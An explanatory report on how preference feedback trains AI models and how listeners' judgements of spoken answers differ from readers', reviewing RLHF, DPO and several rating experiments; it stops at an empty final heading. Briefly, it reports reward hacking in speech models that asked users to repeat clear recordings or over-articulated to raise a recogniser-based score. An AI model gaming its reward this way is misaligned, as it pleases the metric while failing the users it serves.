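# What preference feedback from spoken interactions would teach AI models

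## How preference feedback trains a model, and what changes when answers are spoken

Preference feedback is any evidence of which answers people prefer that developers can use to train an AI model. People give some of it on purpose, by voting between two answers or clicking a thumbs-up. Developers infer the rest from behaviour, such as when someone rephrases a question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Preference training comes later and strongly influences how long, formal and friendly their answers are.

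Most of the people who made those judgements read the answers. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) objected that language models had learned from annotators who read, while people who use voice assistants, an obvious use for such models, listen. A model trained on listeners' judgements might answer differently.

### From a choice to a trained model

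The standard method for training a model on preference feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

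Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair marked. For example, the model writes two replies to "How do I start running?", and a rater reads both and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only the choice itself. The chosen answer may be wrong. As Lambert points out, it is often just the better of the two, and two wrong answers still make a usable pair.

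A reward model turns many such verdicts into a score for any answer, including answers that nobody has rated. It is usually a language model itself, with an altered last layer that puts out a single number, the reward. To fit these numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired contests, which works for football teams as well as for answers:

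P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r_A = 1.5 and r_B = 0.5, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case the correction pushes the two rewards towards each other. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73 per cent.

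The formula can also be used to estimate rewards from votes. Suppose 75 of 100 readers prefer A, and 75 of 100 listeners prefer B. The best-fitting reward gap is ln 3, about 1.1, in A's favour for readers and in B's favour for listeners. If developers pool the two groups without recording who read and who listened, the best-fitting gap is zero, and the reward model scores the answers as equally good, which is wrong for both audiences.

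In the last step, the language model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times a measure of how far the model's output has drifted from that of the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. Even so, training can raise the score without improving the answers, a failure researchers call reward hacking. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases from speech. One model began to ask users to repeat recordings that were clear. Another, whose reward depended partly on how accurately a recogniser could transcribe its speech, slowed down and over-articulated.

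*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO treats an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the starting model. Training uses this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

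Lambert places RLHF between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly affects style and qualities that are hard to specify. No program can confirm that a spoken answer about how to take up running is good, so training for everyday conversation probably still depends heavily on people's judgement, or an AI model's imitation of it.

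### Four kinds of signal

The arithmetic is the same wherever the verdicts come from, but some sources are far more informative than others.

Paid raters compare answers side by side, usually before a model's release and under written guidelines. They supply complete pairs, and their employer can check the work. But they don't need the answers themselves, so a rater who picks the better of two running plans does not then follow it. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that trained annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. Lambert also considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

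Explicit ratings from users come from people who wanted the answer, moments after they got it. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of the model's messages get one. (They classify hearts as implicit signals, but hearts are explicit ratings because users give them on purpose.) A heart rates a single answer without comparing it to another. It comes without a reason, and it leaves out everyone who didn't bother to rate. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even proper ones, and some rate in bad faith. Someone listening while driving has no message to press, so a voice product must ask for the rating aloud or wait until the conversation is over.

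Implicit feedback is a by-product of the conversation, usually found in the user's next turn. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) divide negative feedback into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. Positive feedback takes the form of praise and is rare. Speech adds other behaviour to interpret, especially barge-in, when the user speaks over the system before it has finished. The developer has to guess the motive, because the user may have heard a mistake or may have heard enough of a correct answer.

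Researchers disagree about how much such feedback is worth. Liu and colleagues call it noisy, partly because some users praise a model for going along with a harmful request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback helps models fix the faults users complain about, and that the AI judges used in earlier studies often miss the improvement. They accept that some feedback reflects only personal taste, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. When they had a model sort real complaints and corrections, it classified just under half as feedback that should apply to everyone with the same question. So even on this favourable view, a developer would have to filter out about half of the material before training on it.

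Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if that person is active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users don't give this signal deliberately; the company calculates it from its logs. It doesn't show which answer brought a person back, or why. Designers of recommendation systems have struggled with this for years. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes retention as feedback on many interactions together, which mostly arrives several hours late. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses signals from the user's near-term activity as a stand-in, because they are more plentiful and easier to trace to a cause. People might return to a voice assistant because its answers are accurate, because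 they enjoy its company, or because it came with their car.

### What a listener judges

A reader can take in an answer in any order and at any speed, but a listener has to follow the order and pace of the voice. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer lasts two minutes, and a listener who wants only the last item has to sit through the rest. Cho and colleagues describe speech as serial and transient, and cite research finding that listening takes more mental effort than reading. *Rewriting the Script* (2023), a paper on spoken instructions for complex tasks, adds that what people hear fades faster from working memory than what they see, and warns that reading a written text aloud is not necessarily the right approach. Test designers have started to take this into account. The grading rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, include whether a listener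 could comfortably absorb a reply in one pass.

Speech also changes how raters compare answers. On a screen, a rater can look back and forth between two answers. Recordings have to be played one after the other, so the rater compares the second answer with a memory of the first, which may give the second an advantage. Broukhim and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found no work on whether length bias, raters' tendency to favour longer answers regardless of content, carries over to audio.

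The voice itself can also affect how users rate an answer. Accent and intonation immediately suggest where a speaker comes from, and Broukhim and colleagues warn that what sounds professional in one culture may not in another. Timing matters too, including how long the system is silent before answering and whether it stops when the user starts to talk. A thumbs-down after a spoken answer might therefore reflect the facts, the accent or a two-second pause, and a developer can't tell which from the vote alone.

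### Which part of the system learns

Whether feedback can correct any of these problems depends on the system's design. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two designs in *WavChat*, a survey of spoken dialogue models. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text model composes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads it out. An end-to-end model takes in speech and produces speech without relying on text as an intermediate step.

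The chain lets developers use a strong text model unchanged, but it has weaknesses where the parts connect. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists recognition errors that carry through to later steps, added delay, the loss of tone in transcription, and parts that aren't trained together. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "My phone won't turn on, what should I do?" The transcript is the same whether the user sounds cheerful, and may be looking forward to a new phone, or sounds sad, which calls for sympathy and advice about repairs.

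In a chain, ordinary preference training reaches the text model and so changes the words. It can make replies shorter, or remove bullet points and brackets, which can't be spoken. It has little effect on how the voice sounds or how long it pauses before speaking. To change those, the developers would have to train the text-to-speech software separately, or adjust the module that detects when the user has stopped talking. In some chains, feedback can have a limited effect on the voice, because the text model can attach a label such as "cheerful" or "fast" for the text-to-speech software to follow. Feedback can also penalise the text model for another component's mistake. If the recogniser writes "fifty" when the user said "fifteen", and the user objects to the answer, the text model gets the bad mark even though its reply was sensible for the question it received.

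An end-to-end model has no separate components for words and voice, so a single preference judgement can change both, for better or worse. *WavAlign* (2026) attributes the difficulty to applying one sparse judgement to a dense stream of sound when the same parameters produce both the sound and the meaning. An update that improves the content could therefore make the delivery worse. *WavAlign* applies preference updates only to the part of the output that carries meaning and trains the sound by other means. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) selects its preference pairs using several scores, which cover meaning, sound and style. Developers can also keep the meaning the same in both answers and vary only the emotion, as in some of the work that Broukhim and colleagues review, so that the preference concerns only delivery.

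A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so its own output determines when it starts talking and when it stops to let the other person speak. Preference feedback can then train its timing in the same way.

### How little research there is

Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, found only a handful of works on speech. A year later, Broukhim and colleagues reviewed about 500 papers and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of the 30 analysed emotion, nine were about generating audio (three of them music), and only three aimed to align speech models with people's preferences.

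The count may be a little low. The search dates from March 2025, its final terms included "audio", "music" and "acoustic" but not "speech" or "spoken", and it left out preprints with few citations. Later work includes *SDiaReward* (2026), which fits a reward model to both the audio and transcripts of whole spoken conversations, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for text.

Newer work does not always collect preferences from listeners. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* simulates them with AI feedback. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) observe in *Same Words, Different Judgments* that many other projects convert the answers in text datasets to speech and use the result as audio data. If the preferences in those datasets came from readers, these projects implicitly assume that a listener would have picked the same answer.

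## The same answers read and heard: a 2026 rating experiment

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim and colleagues tested that assumption by having one group of people read answers and another group listen to the same answers, then comparing their ratings. Their main result was that the groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, about as many as chance would produce. (A prompt here is a user's request plus any conversation before it.) That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, but some of the other results are stronger.

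### The design

The answers came from PRISM, a public collection of typed conversations with AI models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants rated the replies to their own messages on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Up to four models answered the opening message. After that, both replies in each turn came from the model the participant had rated highest, so they differed less in style and content than the first replies.

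Broukhim and colleagues drew 100 prompts, with two answers each, from the conversations in which people could talk about anything. Of these prompts, 64 came from later in a conversation, so the same model wrote both answers. The researchers made sure that a quarter of the pairs differed in length by at least 449 characters, or roughly half a minute of speech. The text-to-speech program Kokoro read every answer in the same neutral female voice. The team checked the clips for mispronunciations and left out offensive or distressing material.

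They recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned them at random to read or to listen. Twelve failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person worked through 20 prompts, so each answer received eight to ten ratings from each group. Both groups read the request and the earlier conversation on screen and got the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once and could then replay it. Everyone rated each answer on a hidden 1–100 scale like PRISM's, then voted for one answer or a tie. Listeners took 136 seconds per prompt and readers took 79, though the two groups found the task equally difficult.

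### How listeners' ratings differed

Length bias is well documented in written answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest in human preference data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew. Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent it in PRISM by instructing the models to stay within 50 words, but longer replies still scored somewhat higher.

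Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher. The same increase in length was associated with 4.92 extra points from readers and 3.52 from listeners, so the effect was about 40 per cent larger in text. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If length affected both groups' ratings equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 4.5 per cent of such experiments. Even if the difference is real, a reward model fitted to these listeners' ratings would still learn to favour longer answers, but less strongly than one fitted to the readers' ratings.

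Listeners also chose winners when their ratings of the two answers were closer together. When readers voted for one of the answers, their ratings differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues call this a narrower decision threshold, although an average gap isn't strictly a threshold, and the answers may have seemed more alike when heard. Either way, the smaller gaps matter to developers who turn ratings into preference pairs. The median gap was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners, so a rule that discards pairs with a gap below 25 would keep most of the readers' choices but lose most of the listeners'.

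The second answer also scored about 2.6 points higher than the first. The advantage was about the same for readers, who also saw the answers in sequence, so it seems to come from presenting answers one at a time, whether on screen or aloud. Developers can cancel it out on average by varying the order between raters, as the researchers did here. In 23 per cent of audio trials, listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

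Finally, listeners scored the answers about 7 points higher than the PRISM participants who had held the original conversations, while readers' scores were within half a point of the participants'. In an earlier version of the paper, listeners were close to the PRISM scores and readers were 8 points below them. All the comparisons with PRISM moved by the same 8.4 points between versions, so the revision must have changed the PRISM baseline. The gap of about 7 points between listeners and readers stayed the same.

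That gap makes it risky to mix scores from the two groups. If a developer built a preference pair from an answer people had heard and one people had read, the spoken answer would start about 7 points ahead. Listeners may have given higher scores partly because of the voice. When a listener rated a clip's sound quality one standard deviation higher, they rated its content about 8 points higher, even though the instructions asked them to judge the two separately.

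### Three reversals

Broukhim and colleagues looked closely at the three prompts on which readers and listeners differed most. On each prompt, the two groups preferred different answers.

One user had written, "Talk about an interesting fact about fishes." Answer A gave three facts with some elaboration, and answer B gave one. Readers scored A at 82 and B at 48, while listeners scored A at 58 and B at 91. A reader complained that B "only gave one", while a listener thought A "went off course" by giving three when the user had asked for one. Readers seem to have considered the extra facts thorough, and listeners seem to have considered them padding.

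Another user asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline. Answer B told the richer story, but it crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. B scored 45 with readers and 90 with listeners, while the other answer scored 73 with both groups. Some listeners noticed the abrupt ending, and one wrote that B had "glitch sounds" but "tells a much better story though". The researchers suggest that listeners didn't notice that the story fell short of six months, because this is harder to check during 72 seconds of narration than on a page. If so, preference feedback from listeners could reward an engaging answer that doesn't do what the user asked. Later experiments with voice assistants examine whether listeners also miss factual errors.

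In the remaining case, a user wanted something lighter to watch. Answer B made a reasonable recommendation, then continued with invented dialogue. Readers called the dialogue "extra junk" but still rated B slightly higher than the other answer, at 68 to 66. Listeners gave B 34 and the other answer 75, and one said that B "just went off the rails". Listeners probably rated B lower because they couldn't skip the dialogue.

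These are the three most extreme cases out of 100, so luck probably exaggerated the differences, and a repeat of the experiment would likely find smaller ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that people rate content they can check higher when they read it, and content they experience higher when they hear it.

When they sorted the prompts by type, the gaps between the groups were widest for open-ended and creative requests and narrowest for factual questions and explanations. But there were only three creative-writing prompts, and type did not significantly predict the size of the effect. A difference in length between the two answers predicted it better.

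Among 658 written explanations, listeners' more often included the words "user" and "help", while readers' more often included "detail" and "response". Listeners may have been judging whether the answer helped the user, and readers may have been judging it as a piece of writing, but word counts can't establish this.

### What the 53 per cent does and doesn't show

To get the main figure, Broukhim and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each answer and counted the one with the higher average as the winner, even if it led by a fraction of a point. With only 100 prompts, 53 agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 43 to 63 per cent.

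The figure should be compared with how often people agree when they all receive the answers in the same form. On the 30-prompt subsets used for follow-up tests, two halves of one group picked the same winner only about 54 to 56 per cent of the time, hardly more often than readers and listeners did.

Noise can produce such low agreement. Suppose one answer in each pair really is more popular, and a small group of raters identifies it with probability p. Two such groups agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.66, they agree only 55 per cent of the time, even though each group is right about two times in three. The benchmark compares half-groups, which have fewer raters and so noisier averages, and two full groups of listeners would probably agree more often. Still, a developer can't tell from the 53 per cent alone whether listeners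 want different answers or whether nine people are too few to identify the favourite.

A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence. For each rater and prompt, Broukhim and colleagues subtracted the rating of one answer from the rating of the other to get the direction and strength of that person's preference. The model fitted much better when they let the effect of hearing the answers differ from prompt to prompt (p < 0.001), and hearing did not shift preferences in a consistent direction across all prompts. The estimated effects had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If they follow a bell curve, listening shifts the preference by more than 13 points on about a third of prompts, and by more than 25 on about one in twenty.

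This test uses the size of every rating, whereas a count of winners records only which average was higher. It also estimates how much ratings vary from person to person, so that ordinary disagreement isn't mistaken for an effect of listening. A rough calculation from the published figures supports the same conclusion. Given the scatter in the ratings and about nine raters per group, chance alone would put the readers' gap and the listeners' gap about 9 points apart on a typical prompt, but the actual median difference was 13 points.

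However, the model doesn't show how often the favourite changed. Readers generally rated answers further apart than listeners did, and if listening had only weakened every preference without reversing any, the size of the shift would still have varied by prompt. Weaker preferences aren't the whole explanation, though, because on the fish prompt the preference reversed by a wide margin. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that the medium changes how strongly people prefer particular answers and sometimes which one they prefer, but it doesn't support the claim that reversals happen on nearly half of all prompts.

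### How many raters are enough

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from lenient raters or chance. The reliability of a single rater was poor, at 0.33 in audio and 0.30 in text, but averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.82 and 0.79, which is considered good. The differences between audio and text were not significant, so these listeners were about as consistent as the readers.

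The number nine follows from a standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, which *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends for planning rating studies. With r as the reliability of one rater, the number needed to reach 0.8 is:

n = 0.8 × (1 − r) / (r × 0.2)

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require eight listeners at r = 0.333, or between nine and ten readers at r = 0.295. Three raters would reach only about 0.6.

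Some kinds of prompt need more than nine raters. On a subset of 30 prompts from later in a conversation, where both answers came from the same model, a single rater's reliability fell to 0.17 for listeners and 0.09 for readers. By the same formula, those prompts would need about 19 listeners or 43 readers. Developers who improve a model by comparing several of its own answers also have to choose between answers that are this hard to tell apart.

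The reliability figures also reflect how well raters separate all 200 answers, including good answers to one question from bad answers to another. Preference training depends on choosing between the two answers in a pair, which is harder. Reliability can therefore be 0.8 even when two halves of a group barely agree on the winners. A single rater picked the same winner as the whole group only about 60 per cent of the time, in both audio and text.

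Ranking whole systems is a different task and can take many more people. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in Indian languages, the ranking became stable only with 100 to 200 raters.

### Other voices and a spoken history

The main experiment used one voice and showed the earlier conversation as text. Broukhim and colleagues ran two follow-ups to test whether these choices affected the results. Each used new raters and 30 of the prompts.

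For the voice test, 48 people heard the answers in one of three other voices: a male voice from Kokoro, a fast, lively one from a program called Chatterbox, or a higher-pitched female one called Serena. In the history test, 45 people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. Some heard one voice read both sides, and the others heard separate voices for the user and the assistant.

| Form of the answers | Average gap when raters chose a winner | Extra points for the same increase in length |
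|---|---|---|
| **Voice test** | | |
| Text | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original voice | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Male voice | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Chatterbox | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| Serena | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| **History test** | | |
| Text | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| Spoken answers, written history | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Spoken history, one voice | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Spoken history, two voices | 29.1 | 1.3 |

The smaller gaps appeared with three of the four voices. Chatterbox, the fourth, fell between those three and text, and the data can't show which it belongs with. Length bias was stronger than in text for Chatterbox and weaker for the other three voices. Each new voice had 15 to 17 raters, so these estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to generalize that listeners care less about length than readers do.

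The history test raises a bigger doubt, because the listeners' gaps were nearly as wide as the readers' when they heard two voices talk, the arrangement most like a real spoken conversation. The result with one voice is hard to interpret, since 10 of its 22 raters gave almost everything a similar score. The small gaps in the main experiment may come partly from switching between a written conversation and a spoken answer. If so, a developer who calibrated a voice assistant's training data on the main result would set the cut-off too low.

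The experiment has other limits. The participants judged answers to other people's questions and never spoke to a system themselves. Synthetic speech lacks much of the hesitation and emotion of a human voice. The answers came from 2023 models, which wrote them for a screen. The experiment therefore tests the common practice of reading such text aloud, and people might rate answers written for speech differently. All the raters lived in the United States, and 88 per cent were native English speakers. Location may matter, since one model in PRISM ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. The researchers also removed sensitive material, so the results don't cover how people react to a spoken refusal.

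### AI ratings as stand-ins for listeners

Having nine listeners rate each answer is expensive, so Broukhim and colleagues also asked AI models to rate the same answers, ten times as text and ten times as audio. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash. For spoken answers, each model's average scores correlated with the listeners' at 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. For written answers, the correlations with readers' scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

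The AI scores still missed the listeners' averages by 12 to 14 points, about half the typical gap between a listener's preferred answer and the other one. They may be more useful for deciding where to use more human raters. When an AI model scored two answers far apart, human raters also tended to agree with each other. The researchers suggest that two raters could replace three when the AI's gap exceeds 9 points in audio or 23 in text. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, choosing the better description of how someone speaks. In that task, two listeners agreed on 67 per cent of items, and an AI judge matched the listeners' majority more often as the gap between its own scores widened.

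How closely AI judges' scores match people's depends on the model. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), the scores of two human judges correlated at 0.60 on average. Gemini's scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, but GPT-4o's did so at only 0.36.

AI judges' ratings can also correlate well with listeners' ratings and still be systematically biased. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one property of a recording at a time and compared AI judges with 15 human listeners. When two clips had the same meaning but one used richer wording, the AI judges preferred the richer one 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The listeners preferred it 55 per cent of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Padding the shorter clip with silence or repeating it didn't make the judges prefer it, so they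 were responding to the wording and not merely to the duration. Both the judges and the listeners favoured louder clips, although volume added nothing to the quality of the speech. If a developer replaced listeners with judges like these, training could bring back the preference for wordiness that listening seems to weaken.

Some tests of AI judges also rely on the assumption that Broukhim and colleagues examined. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted written chatbot conversations to speech to test whether a judge could still assess the words when it heard them, and they used the original readers' votes as the correct answers. Those votes are reasonable labels for that purpose, but a high score shows that the judge can predict what readers preferred, which may not be what listeners would choose.

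## Training a model on listeners' choices: the SpeechPref study

Cho and colleagues first surveyed how people rate answers when they read them and when they hear them. They then collected about 20,000 choices from people who only listened, called the dataset SpeechPref, and trained two language models on it. Listeners usually preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models. But a well-written instruction achieved much of the same effect, and the researchers did not train a model on readers' choices for comparison.

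### What listeners marked down

The requests came from Dolly-15K, a public collection of human-written instructions. Cho and colleagues removed those that people are unlikely to speak aloud, such as requests for code, and kept ones like "Why can camels survive for long without water?" They picked 80 at random, generated answers with GPT-4 and converted the answers to speech with Amazon's software. Three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria. Every annotator did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order.

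| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. An answer could lose points on length for being too short or too long, but 90 per cent of the low scores for length were for being too long. Likewise, 87.5 per cent of the low scores for information were for giving too much. Annotators agreed less about length than about anything else, so no single length suited all listeners.

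The correctness scores can't show whether listeners judge accuracy as well as readers do, because nearly every answer got full marks. With 240 ratings, an average of 1.97 means that readers took off about seven points in total, and 1.99 means that listeners took off two or three. If four of the 80 answers had contained a minor error that every reader caught and every listener missed, the averages would have been 1.95 and 2.00, a gap that is easy to overlook. The survey also had no answer key, so a full mark could mean that the answer was right or that the annotator didn't know it was wrong. To measure whether people notice errors, a study would need to include answers with known errors.

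### Rules from radio

Radio journalists have long written for people who can't reread a sentence. In its guide to broadcast writing, UF/IFAS, an institute at the University of Florida, tells them to write simply and clearly. Cho and colleagues took their rules mainly from two books on radio. The rules include giving each idea its own sentence, putting the subject near the start, limiting names and numbers, and avoiding hyphenated adjectives and tongue twisters. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, passes on similar advice from the American broadcaster NPR, which asks reporters in its guide whether they would ever call a country "war-torn" in conversation.

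The researchers turned these rules into an instruction that the model receives before each request. The instruction also forbids brackets and lists. If an answer has many steps, the model should give the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more. A second version added five sample answers, three of which end by asking whether the user would like to learn more.

### How the researchers made and used the pairs

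An instruction covers only what its writers thought of, so Cho and colleagues also wanted to learn from listeners' choices. To get pairs of answers that differed in how well they suited speech, they combined three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Falcon 7B), four instructions ranging from one sentence to a detailed set of rules, and three levels of randomness. With the original human-written answer, this gave 37 ways to answer a request and 666 possible pairings.

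Annotators heard the request and both answers, in random order, and never saw the text. They had to listen to both answers in full before they chose one, said how much better it was and briefly explained why.

The 71 annotators, who were not a random sample of listeners, each began with ten trial items that the researchers had also judged. Those whose choices differed too much from the researchers' got feedback and tried again. Some found the task too open-ended, so the researchers gave them a list of criteria to consult. The feedback and criteria probably made the choices more consistent, but they also mean that SpeechPref partly reflects the researchers' own view of a good spoken answer.

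Although the annotators judged recordings, the models trained only on the words. Cho and colleagues used Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B, two small open models, and tried both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. Reinforcement learning was harder to manage because some versions with high reward scores produced degenerate text or repeated one pattern of response, so the researchers had to read samples to decide which version to keep. In a direct comparison, DPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning for OLMo and equally well for Falcon. The main results use DPO.

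### How often the trained models won

For each comparison between two models, listeners judged 60 pairs of answers to requests that the researchers had kept out of training. Every adapted version beat the original model, with the share of wins exceeding the share of losses by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points.

The best versions combined DPO with the instruction and sample answers. According to the paper's abstract, listeners preferred the combined versions or called a tie in 76.2 per cent of comparisons on average (the introduction gives 75.3 per cent). This figure looks more impressive than it is because it includes ties. Two equally good models would also score above 50 per cent if some comparisons ended in a tie.

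It is less certain that preference training adds much to a good instruction. The combined version beat the version with only the instruction and samples by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon, but with 60 pairs, chance can move such a margin by roughly 20 points in either direction. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two methods add to each other, which is plausible, but these comparisons don't establish it. GPT-4, a stronger model, also gained a great deal from the written guidance alone. GPT-4 with the guidance won or tied 88.3 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 without it, and beat the best Falcon version by 10 points.

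The win rates also don't show that listeners teach a model something readers wouldn't, since readers might have rejected many of the same rambling answers. To test whether listeners' choices add anything, the researchers would have had to collect readers' choices on the same pairs, train a second model on them and have listeners compare the two models. The evidence that listeners and readers want different things comes from the survey and the 2026 rating experiment, neither of which involved training a model.

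### What changed in the answers

Cho and colleagues measured the answers' reading ease with the Flesch score, which rises as words and sentences get shorter. They also measured sentence depth, which is the number of layers of grammar in a sentence and rises when one clause sits inside another. Their third measure was unspeakable characters, which are symbols such as asterisks and brackets.

| Model | Words | Reading ease | Sentence depth | Unspeakable characters |
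|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, original | 211 | 51.1 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| OLMo, instruction and samples | 109 | 49.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 50.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| OLMo, both | 96 | 51.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Falcon, original | 45 | 49.7 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Falcon, instruction and samples | 48 | 61.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Falcon, DPO | 41 | 65.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Falcon, both | 51 | 69.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4, original | 182 | 52.5 | 6.2 | 35.1 |
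| GPT-4, instruction and samples | 40 | 71.0 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

At an ordinary speaking rate, OLMo's answers shrank from about 84 seconds of speech to 38. The instruction and samples alone nearly halved the length, while DPO alone cut it by 17 per cent. OLMo's language didn't get simpler, and its sentences became slightly more complex whenever it used the samples. Falcon's answers were already short, and the main change was easier wording.

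Training seems to have reduced lists more than instructions did. GPT-4 produced lists or other unspeakable content in 13.6 per cent of its answers even when instructed not to, compared with 1.2 per cent for the best Falcon version. (GPT-4 does better on unspeakable characters in the table, probably because that count ignores the digits and full stops in a numbered list.) When a user asked for three animals that lay eggs, the Falcon version without DPO produced "1. Chicken 2. Frog 3. Turtle". That answer lost to a full sentence naming chickens, ducks and turkeys.

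The trained Falcon model also asked better follow-up questions, which were a reason for 37 per cent of its wins over the version with only the instruction and samples. One of those wins shows that this kind of feedback can miss a likely factual error. The user had asked who maintains a Japanese expressway, and both answers named a railway company, which is unlikely to maintain a road. The winning answer then offered more information.

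The trained Falcon model sometimes asked a question instead of giving an answer. When a user asked for help avoiding credit card debt, it said that it could offer some tips and asked whether the user would like to hear them. GPT-4 gave three tips and won the comparison. Providing an answer was a reason for 32 per cent of GPT-4's wins over this model. The test may have made follow-up questions look better than they are in use, because each conversation ended after one reply and annotators didn't have to say yes and wait for the answer.

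Cho and colleagues also trained a separate reward model only to score answers, so that no model could have been trained to score well on it. It ranked the versions in roughly the same order as listeners did but greatly exaggerated the advantage of those trained with DPO.

### Why the best Falcon model wrote longer answers

Listeners in the survey complained about length, yet the Falcon version they liked best averaged 51 words per answer, up from 45 for the original Falcon. The survey answers came from GPT-4, and a newer version that the researchers measured later averaged about 180 words. Shortening an answer of that length saves a listener a lot of time, whereas adding six words to a 45-word answer, which takes 18 seconds, adds only about two seconds. The increase may not be real, since the original Falcon's average is uncertain by about ten words.

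If it is real, more frequent follow-up questions could account for it, since "Would you like more information on this topic?" adds eight words to a response. Listeners also sometimes wanted more content. When a user asked which nation had once colonised Goa, the trained Falcon model answered only "Portugal" and lost to a longer GPT-4 answer that included some background.

So these listeners seem to have disliked excess, and a model that is already brief can improve by saying slightly more. This fits the 2026 rating experiment, in which most of the models were told to be brief and listeners rated longer answers higher. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a model that converses in speech, similarly calls for short clauses in spoken text but permits "light redundancy", such as restating a point after "in short".

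### Style and accuracy

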